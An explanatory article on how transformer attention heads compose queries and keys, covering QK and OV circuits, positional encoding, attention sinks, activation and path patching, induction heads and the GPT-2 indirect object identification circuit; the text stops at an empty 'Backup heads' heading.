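# How transformer layers build attention queries, and how to trace what a prediction reads from its context

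## Attention, queries and the ways layers combine

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, revises those vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. At each position, the network computes a vector called a query, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and copies the most information from the positions whose keys match best.

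Past the first layer, a transformer computes the query at each position from a vector that earlier layers have already revised, so the query depends on more than the word at that position. To explain why a model drew on one part of its context and ignored another, we need to know what those layers contributed to the query and to the keys it was compared with. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, studies this problem. Much of its vocabulary for attention comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), based on work at the AI company Anthropic on toy models of at most two layers.

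### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). A lookup table called the embedding maps each token to a learned vector, which has 8,192 entries in Llama 3 70B. A token's position is its place in the sequence.

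Each position then has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer holds two sorts of component. Attention heads, several to a layer, move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without access to any other. Heads and MLPs alike compute something from the running vector and add the result back to it, so at any depth the residual stream at position $i$ is a plain sum:

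$$x_i = \text{embedding}_i + \text{outputs of earlier heads at } i + \text{outputs of earlier MLPs at } i$$

Elhage and colleagues describe this sum as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it by writing its negative. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head in its last layer therefore reads from a sum of 145 vectors: the outputs of the 132 heads and 11 MLPs in earlier layers, the token embedding and the position embedding (leaving aside constant bias terms).

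An attention head attends to a position, so the common statement that it attends to a token is misleading. After a few layers, the vector at that position may hold a lot of information about the surrounding text and little about the original token.

### One attention head, step by step

An attention head moves information to a query position $i$ from source positions $j$. In models that generate text, a mask limits the source positions to $i$ itself and those before it. The head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and works as follows.

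1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the residual stream at the query position.
2. It computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each source position.
3. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ gives an attention score for each source. Real models divide it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query, because the variance of a dot product grows with the number of entries.
4. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights $A_{ij}$, all positive and summing to one.
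5. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each source and averages the values using those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
6. It adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

The researcher Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates this with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The query at "in" might encode "last token of a proper noun", and the key at "Tower" might mark that position as one. The value there might hold "located in Paris", which earlier layers worked out and stored. The head's job is transport; it does not look up the fact. (The example is an invented illustration of the mechanism, not a measurement.)

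Putting the steps together shows that four matrices act as two. The unscaled score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the head's output is $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$, with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the first combination the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit decides where a head attends. The OV circuit decides what it writes once it attends there. To show that the two come apart, they propose running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, with normalisation set aside, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity sat in the choice of where to look.

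### How a query splits into parts

Because the residual stream is a sum and $W_Q$ is a linear map, a query ought to split into one piece per earlier component. One obstacle stands in the way. Models normalise the residual stream before a head uses it. In the common version, LayerNorm, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which has replaced it in many recent models, only rescales the vector by its root-mean-square size. In both, the division is the sole nonlinear step. So a researcher records the divisor from an actual run, holds it fixed, and folds the rest into the neighbouring matrices. If $c^{(1)}, c^{(2)}, \dots$ are the embedding and the outputs of earlier components at position $i$, then

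$$q_i = W_Q c^{(1)} + W_Q c^{(2)} + \dots \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \big(W_Q c^{(a)}\big) \cdot k_j$$

Each attention score is a sum of contributions that earlier components make through the query. The key is also a sum over earlier components, so the score can be written as a sum over pairs, with one component on the query side and one on the key side. For a last-layer head in GPT-2 small, there are about 21,000 pairs per score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ themselves into rank-one pieces, so the QK circuit becomes a set of interactions between query-side and key-side pieces.

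A small example, without the $\sqrt{d}$ scaling, shows what one such part can do. Two source positions have keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. With only the token's embedding at the query position, the query is $(1,1)$, so both scores are 2 and each source position gets a weight of 0.5. If an earlier head then writes something at the query position that $W_Q$ turns into $(0,1.5)$, the query becomes $(1,2.5)$. The first score stays at 2 and the second rises to 5. The weights become about 0.05 and 0.95, so the head now copies almost entirely from the second position.

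Part of a query affects the attention weights only if it changes the sources' scores by different amounts. If the earlier head had contributed $(1.5,1.5)$, both scores would have risen by 3 and the weights would have stayed at one half each, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Even a large part of a query can therefore leave the weights unchanged.

The split also attributes each part only to the last component that produced it. If the part $(0,1.5)$ came from a head in layer 5, that head may have been passing on something that layer 2 computed, and the sum doesn't show this. The split also treats the divisor as fixed, but deleting one component from a real run changes the divisor and so rescales all the others.

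### Q-, K- and V-composition

A later head can use an earlier component's output through any of three matrices, and Elhage and colleagues distinguish these cases.

- Q-composition: the earlier output sits in the residual stream at the query position, passes through the later head's $W_Q$, and changes its query.
- K-composition: the earlier output sits at a source position, passes through $W_K$, and changes the key there.
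- V-composition: the earlier output sits at a source position, passes through $W_V$, and changes the value that the later head carries away.

The worked example was a case of Q-composition. Q- and K-composition both act before the softmax, so they change which positions the later head attends to. The information from the earlier component may help select a position without appearing in the later head's output.

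V-composition links two movements of information without changing the later head's attention weights. If one head copies information from position $m$ to position $j$, and a later head copies it from $j$ to $i$, the pair behaves like one extra head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and output matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together fetch information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suspect this is why they often saw heads attending to the previous token and none attending two tokens back. Q- and K-composition can't be simplified this way because a softmax separates the earlier head's output from the later head's.

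The weights alone give a first hint of which heads might compose. For Q-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later head's $W_{QK}^\top$ by the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, then divide the Frobenius norm of the result (the root of the summed squares of its entries) by the product of the two matrices' norms. K- and V-composition have matching formulas. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) treats the same quantity as a general measure of how strongly two heads relate. A high score means the later head is sensitive to directions the earlier head can write in. Experiments are needed to determine whether the earlier head does write in those directions on a given sentence, and whether the prediction depends on it.

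*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) tests composition directly in a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. The model saw two different names followed by a repeat of one of them, and had to output the name that occurred only once. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from one of the second head's three inputs at a time. Accuracy dropped by about 100% when it was subtracted from the query input, 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input, so this model relied mainly on Q- and V-composition. Random guessing among the six names in the vocabulary would be right one time in six, so the near-zero accuracy in the query case is worse than chance. The subtraction seems to have steered the head towards wrong answers as well as depriving it of information, so the percentages measure how much the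 model depended on each input rather than how much information each input carried.

### Position and resting places

So far the score has depended only on what the residual stream contains. GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a learned position vector to the stream at the start, which makes position one more part of the query. Most recent models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which leave the stream unchanged and rotate each query and key, two entries at a time, by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects the dot product only through the difference in angles, so the score becomes $q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$, where $R$ is the rotation for one step. The pairs rotate at different speeds, by default from one radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth. *LeRoPE* (2026) makes these speeds learnable. Rotation is linear, so the query still splits into parts, but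 each distance between tokens has its own QK matrix.

In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed that RoPE makes attention fade with distance when queries and keys are constant vectors, but not when they are random ones. This qualifies the often-repeated claim by RoPE's inventors that it makes attention fade with distance. They also proved that for any query and any distance, some key draws the most attention at exactly that distance. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, they found a few heads that use the fast-turning pairs to attend to a fixed offset, such as the previous token. The model mostly favours the slow pairs, which they suspect carry meaning.

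Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is a good match. In that case, the attention usually goes to an attention sink, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention but contributes little information. The sink is most often the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt. The paper also describes a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. That marker has the smallest value vector of the tokens plotted in the paper, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

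In an attention map, a weight of 0.9 on the first token probably means that the head is inactive. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at its source token. The first token's keys are also short, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that they receive high weights because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. Giving heads a dedicated sink helps only partly. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that some heads kept using the first token even with a dedicated sink, and the paper's final design omits it.

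### Ablation and patching

Ablation means removing a component's output and recording what gets worse. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not inherently a neutral value inside a network. Both methods remove everything the component was supplying, relevant or not, and can understate its importance because other heads sometimes compensate. In one study they cite, these other heads made up for about 70% of the loss.

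Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter inserts an activation from the Louvre run at the same place in the Colosseum run and measures how far the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts share their language, grammar and type of question, so a shift points to components that handle the landmark. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs that activation.

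An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching confines it to one route, for example from a given head into the query of a given later head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. Run the model on an original and an altered prompt and save all activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original output.
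3. Record the query that the receiving head would have computed under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only that recorded query, and measure the change in the prediction.

The procedure recomputes MLPs along the route it tests, so the route can pass through an MLP but not through another head. The receiver can also be a head's key or value input.

### Telling a changed query from a changed key

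In the earlier example, a head shifted from even attention to weights of 0.05 and 0.95 because its query changed from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2.5)$. Suppose instead that the query stays at $(1,1)$ and an earlier head writes at the second source position, changing that position's key from $(0,2)$ to $(0,5)$. The scores are again 2 and 5, so the weights are again 0.05 and 0.95. Because each score is the dot product of a query and a key, the attention pattern alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

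Patching one side at a time shows whether the query or the keys caused the change in attention. The first test inserts only the query from the run with lopsided attention into the baseline run, where attention is even. If Q-composition was responsible, the weights jump to 0.05 and 0.95. If the keys were responsible, the weights stay even, and inserting only the keys produces the jump.

Sometimes neither insertion does anything. Writing the changes as $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$,

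$$(q+\Delta q)\cdot(k+\Delta k) = q\cdot k + \Delta q\cdot k + q\cdot\Delta k + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k$$

and the last term exists only when both sides have changed. Give the vectors a third entry, zero everywhere in the baseline, and let earlier layers write 1 into it on the query side and 3 into it at the second source. The query $(1,1,1)$ meets the key $(0,2,3)$ and scores 5. Patch in the query alone and it meets $(0,2,0)$, for a score of 2; patch in the key alone and the score is again 2. A researcher who tried only these two patches would conclude that neither side mattered. Running the test in reverse catches the mistake: begin with the lopsided run, restore the baseline query, and the preference vanishes, as it does on restoring the baseline key. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an AND gate, where either input is necessary and neither is sufficient. Once the responsible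 side is known, path patching from each earlier head into that side alone identifies which of them wrote the change.

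## Induction heads: an earlier layer changes the keys

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues analysed a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model uses composition almost entirely to continue text that has started to repeat. After processing A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, it raises the probability that B comes next. For example, the tokeniser splits the name "Dursley" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* into pieces, and once the name has appeared, the model can complete it from its first piece. Elhage and colleagues called the second-layer heads that do this "induction heads".

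One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. A head in such a model raises the probability of an earlier token if statistics learned in training make it a plausible successor to the current one. An induction head raises the probability of whatever token followed the current one earlier in the same text, so it works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

### From the second A to B

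Suppose A is at position 5, B at position 6, and A again at position 20.

1. In the first layer, a head at position 6 attends to position 5 and copies the identity of A into the residual stream at position 6. It does the same everywhere, so every position ends up with a record of the token before it. This is a previous-token head.
2. At position 20, an induction head in the second layer computes its query from the embedding of A.
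3. The induction head's $W_K$ reads the record left by the previous-token head and largely ignores the position's own token. The key at position 6 therefore encodes A, although the token there is B.
4. The query matches that key, and position 6 gets most of the attention.
5. The OV circuit copies B from position 6 and raises its probability as the next token.

Earlier heads affect only the key in this circuit, not the query, and B has almost no influence on whether the head attends to its position. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also divides the circuit into five computations, one of which is routing the query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream. The routing matters because the key has to come from a different part than the query and the value. If $W_K$ read each position's own token instead, the query at position 20 would match position 5, and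 the head would copy A. When the current token has not occurred before, the head uses the start-of-text token as an attention sink.

### Writing the score as a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues showed where this match sits in the mathematics by expanding the attention score of a second-layer head. Leaving normalisation aside, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is

$$x_j = W_E t_j + \sum_h \sum_m A^h_{jm}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_m$$

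where $t_j$ is a vector with a single 1 marking the token at position $j$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and $h$ runs over the first-layer heads. Substituting this sum on both sides of $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives the sum over query-side and key-side pairs described earlier, now traced back to the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues write every term in the form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. Here $A_q$ records how attention moved the query's information between positions, $A_k$ does the same for the key's, and $W$ is a table that scores every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. $\text{Id}$, the identity, means that the information stayed where it was.

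| Term | Source of the query | Source of the key | Terms with 12 first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{Id} \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$ | token at the query position | token at the source position | 1 |
| $A^h \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$ | tokens that head $h$ attended to | token at the source position | 12 |
| $\text{Id} \otimes A^h \otimes W$ | token at the query position | tokens that head $h$ attended to | 12 |
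| $A^h \otimes A^{h'} \otimes W$ | tokens that head $h$ attended to | tokens that head $h'$ attended to | 144 |

$W$ is a different matrix in each term. Induction depends on $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, where $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention one position back, the term adds

$$t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

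to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. This picks out a single entry of $W$, in the row for the current token and the column for the token before the source. If the entries on the diagonal of $W$ are large, the score is high exactly when those two tokens are the same.

A one-layer model has only the $\text{Id} \otimes \text{Id}$ term, so (position aside) its score can depend on the current token and the source token but never on the token before the source. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether that was the missing ingredient. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix every key with the key one position earlier, in a proportion $\sigma(\alpha)$ learned in training:

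$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

With this change, one-layer models became much better at using a long context, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Two-layer models developed this ability earlier in training than they did without the change.

### Finding the heads that compose

To find out which first-layer heads fed which second-layer heads, Elhage and colleagues used the composition score described earlier, less a random baseline. For K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, it is

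$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F} \;-\; \text{the average for random matrices of the same shapes}$$

The subtraction is needed because even two random matrices overlap a little. Most pairs of heads scored below random matrices. The published chart showed substantial K-composition from a single first-layer head into several second-layer heads, and no significant Q- or V-composition. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention on the current token and the one two back. In a separate ablation, removing every path through two heads' OV circuits in a row raised the model's loss only slightly, which supported the finding on V-composition.

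However, the chart was wrong because the code that computed it had a bug: it reordered the matrices in each product to save time. Reordering $AB$ as $BA$ leaves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. The resulting number measured something narrower, roughly whether the earlier head carries into the key the same kind of information that the later head's query reads. An induction head needs that match, so the faulty chart highlighted induction and hid other composition. In the corrected chart, K-composition with the previous-token head is as prominent as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple A B … A account is therefore incomplete for those two heads, whose keys draw on more than one earlier head.

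### Testing the explanation

To test whether induction heads rely on common phrases, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one, even though random tokens lack the statistics of ordinary language. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by this test. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and raise that token's logit (its score before the final softmax). The definition covers only behaviour, so a head can satisfy it by some other mechanism.

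Elhage and colleagues also checked the mechanism using the weights. In the proposed mechanism, the QK term matches a token with itself, and the OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it copies. Both are vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrices that should map tokens back to themselves. Such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues, because a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens reinforces itself. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. When they plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its two matrices were, all the induction heads were in the corner where both sets were strongly positive.

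The heads were chosen for their high K-composition, but this does not make the check circular. The composition score measures only the size of a matrix product, and a large product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues. A more serious weakness is that positive eigenvalues show self-matching only on average. For example, the matrix with rows $(-1,-3)$ and $(2,4)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is negative, so the first token would lower its own score.

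Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided stronger evidence by intervening on running models in a replication, which he reported in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much this recovered of the loss caused by ablating the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the first-layer previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact A B … A matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution comes from attention that these rules don't capture.

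### Shifting the query instead

Some models can produce the same behaviour by changing the query. In GPT-2, where position vectors sit in the residual stream, an attention head can copy a position just as it copies a token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes this version alongside the key-based one. With the same positions as before, an early head at position 20 attends to position 5 because both hold A, and copies position 5's position vector. The later head builds its query from that vector, shifted forward by one so that it matches the position vector at position 6. The shift is easy to store in the weights if position vectors follow sine waves, because a single rotation then turns any position's vector into the next one's.

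Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. The stream has no position vector for a head to copy in RoPE models or in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which add position information only at the inputs to queries and keys.

K-composition and the position-based method give the same attention map, with high weight from position 20 to position 6. Replacing the A at position 5 with another token disrupts this attention in both cases. Restoring the original key at position 6 then recovers it if the model uses K-composition, and restoring the original query at position 20 recovers it if the model uses the position-based method.

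Masked diffusion models need composition in both the query and the key. These models generate text by filling in blanks and can use context on either side of each blank. Every blank holds the same mask token, so its embedding can't indicate which earlier passage to look for. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of this kind and found that a first-layer head copies the left neighbour's identity into the blank and into every possible source, and a later head matches these copies. In the notation above, this is an $A^{\text{prev}} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$ term. Another pair of heads does the same with the right neighbour.

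Catruna and Radoi replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant and briefly retrained the models, so that each attention score splits exactly into terms. Across six models, the term in which one neighbour head supplied both query and key added 2.7 to 8.3 to the induction heads' attention scores, and no other term reached 2.4. Whether induction needs Q-composition therefore depends partly on what is at the query position, because a visible A is enough to form the query, while a blank has to get its query from its neighbours.

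### Induction in larger models

In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating induction heads removed almost all of the improvement in prediction that comes from a longer context. Their evidence for large models was only correlational, but they found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that passes the random-token test and also attends to the matching word in a translation. Researchers have since found induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and heads elsewhere that match an example's class instead of its token.

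Evidence that larger models still depend on previous-token heads is mixed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight of them from Pythia 1B, an open research model, and accuracy on repeated random tokens fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.3%. Both models started with such low accuracy that the test shows little about how strongly they depend on these heads.

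Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, traced individual routes through Qwen3-4B, an open model with 1,152 attention heads. They were studying quantisation, which saves memory and computation by rounding a model's numbers, and had rounded the activations to four bits. They restored the full-precision output of one head at a time and measured how much of the lost log-probability of the correct answer this recovered. On repeated random tokens, 7 of the 12 highest-ranked heads helped when restored alone. Path patching then suggested that a head in layer 2 feeds the queries and keys of heads in layers 22 to 24, which write to the logits. This resembles the two-layer circuit, but spans about twenty layers.

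Sathyanarayanan and Xu restored the query and key inputs together, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two that early head works through. The individual routes between heads, which they call "suggestive", are also uncertain. Of the 120 they tested, 6 gave a clear improvement, and chance alone would produce about 3.

The result was very different on a retrieval task, where the prompt listed 16 pairs of random tokens and the model had to recall the partner of one of them. An A B … A rule could also do this task. None of the 12 highest-ranked heads helped when restored alone, and neither did any of the 122 routes between them. Restoring the top 30 heads together recovered 0.71 of the loss, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.84. Llama-3.2-3B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed the same contrast, recovering 0.74 and 0.59. Restoring only the attention weights of Qwen3-4B's 30 heads recovered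 0.47, so a good part of the damage was in where they attended. Rounding disturbs every head slightly, and repairing one query or key does little while the others remain damaged. A search that patches one route at a time can therefore find nothing even when the answer depends on the heads as a group.

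## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: earlier heads change the query

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it avoids the repeated name. They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and mainly measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences.

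If a head at the final "to" attends more to "Mary" than to the first "John" because "John" is repeated, information about the repetition has to come through the head's query. It can't come through the keys for those two names, because both names appear before the second "John" and the attention mask blocks information from later tokens. In induction, by contrast, an earlier head usually changes the keys.

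### From the second "John" to the query

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction, using path patching at each step. Their altered prompts kept each sentence's template but used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

1. They patched the direct route from each head at the final "to" to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) These name-mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. They also copy names in general: for more than 95% of the names tested, the OV circuit placed the input name among its top five logits, against less than 20% for an average head.
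2. They patched the route from each earlier head into the name movers' queries. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a large effect. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
3. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They pass on the location of the first "John" without attending to it, so other heads must have brought that information to the second "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first (duplicate-token heads). The other two are induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John".
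4. Patching the induction heads' keys led to two previous-token heads, which write "John" into the residual stream at "went".

The route therefore uses K-composition into the induction heads, V-composition into the S-inhibition heads and Q-composition into the name movers. No earlier head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries, so the position-based form of induction seems to play little part here. The induction heads also have an unusual role, since the next word is not "went" and the later heads use the position of the match instead.

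*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) recovers the link from S-inhibition heads to name-mover queries without intervening on the model.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including some weaker heads and two further groups. The last column of the table gives the logit difference after Wang and colleagues removed a whole group from the circuit by mean ablation.

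| Group | Heads | Attends from → to | Logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | 0.24 |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | 2.11 |
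| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary", lowering its logit | 4.07 |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → one or both names | not tested alone |

Removing the S-inhibition heads does far more damage than removing the name movers. Other heads can copy a name, but without the S-inhibition heads the queries at "to" contain little information that distinguishes Mary from John. Wang and colleagues did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also left the MLPs intact throughout, and knocking out all MLPs after the first makes the model fail at the task.

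### Which name, and where it stood

The S-inhibition heads could change the query in two ways so that the name movers attend less to John. They could supply the repeated name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears, or the position of its first occurrence, so that the name movers attend less to that position whatever name is there. In ordinary sentences, both signals point to the same token.

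To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs into the original run. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves its first occurrence. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes both. Replacing the names with random ones, while leaving the pattern of repetition alone, keeps only the position signal. The combinations gave these logit differences:

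| Name signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the six results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the swapped one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random and swapped names. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, and it determines which name the model favors when the two conflict. With the correct name signal and the wrong position signal, the model gives John the higher probability.

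The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The name signal probably comes from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it.

### Before or after "and"

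Wang and colleagues showed that the position signal does not encode absolute position by patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, which left the logit difference at 3.57. They expected the signal to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what kind of text activates a feature. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small, then deleted the layer 5 features one at a time. Deleting any one of three features notably reduced the logit difference. All three appeared to respond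 to repeated names, depending on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and".

They tested this idea without the autoencoder, by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". One set of altered prompts changed the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0%. Distance therefore can't be the main signal. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and preserved only 43%.

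So the wording matters, but the remaining 43% is too much to ignore. "Alongside" also joins two names, so it may have some of the same effect as "and", or the heads may use a second cue to the order of the names. Wang and colleagues' experiments could not separate the effect of being the first name from the effect of coming before "and", because every template joins the names with "and".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied the same signal where it enters the query of name mover 9.9. At first, the composition score that worked on toy models did not reliably rank heads known to interact above random pairs. Merullo et al. then used singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. When they scored the pieces separately, one or two per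 head stood out. In head 8.6, one piece scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of a single head generally cut the name mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

Because each piece writes along a single line, Merullo and colleagues could replace a head's output with any point on that line. For head 8.10, moving the output one way along the line made the name mover attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way made it attend less to the second. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the particular names, so the order of the names can be enough to change the query. Patching these directions between closely matched sentences reduced the logit difference by 97.5%, but made the model switch to the other name in only 35%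 of cases.

Merullo and colleagues also tested longer lists, using prompts that named several objects, then repeated all but one, and the model had to supply the missing object. By varying three of these pieces together, they could direct head 9.9 to different places in the list. Choosing the setting to suit the correct answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The regions for individual objects began to break up at nine or ten. Because they used the correct answer to choose the setting, the gain measures how well the query can be steered, not how well GPT-2 steers it. Still, distinguishing eight objects requires more than a before-or-after signal, so these few directions can carry finer information about order than the two-name task requires.

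### Backup heads

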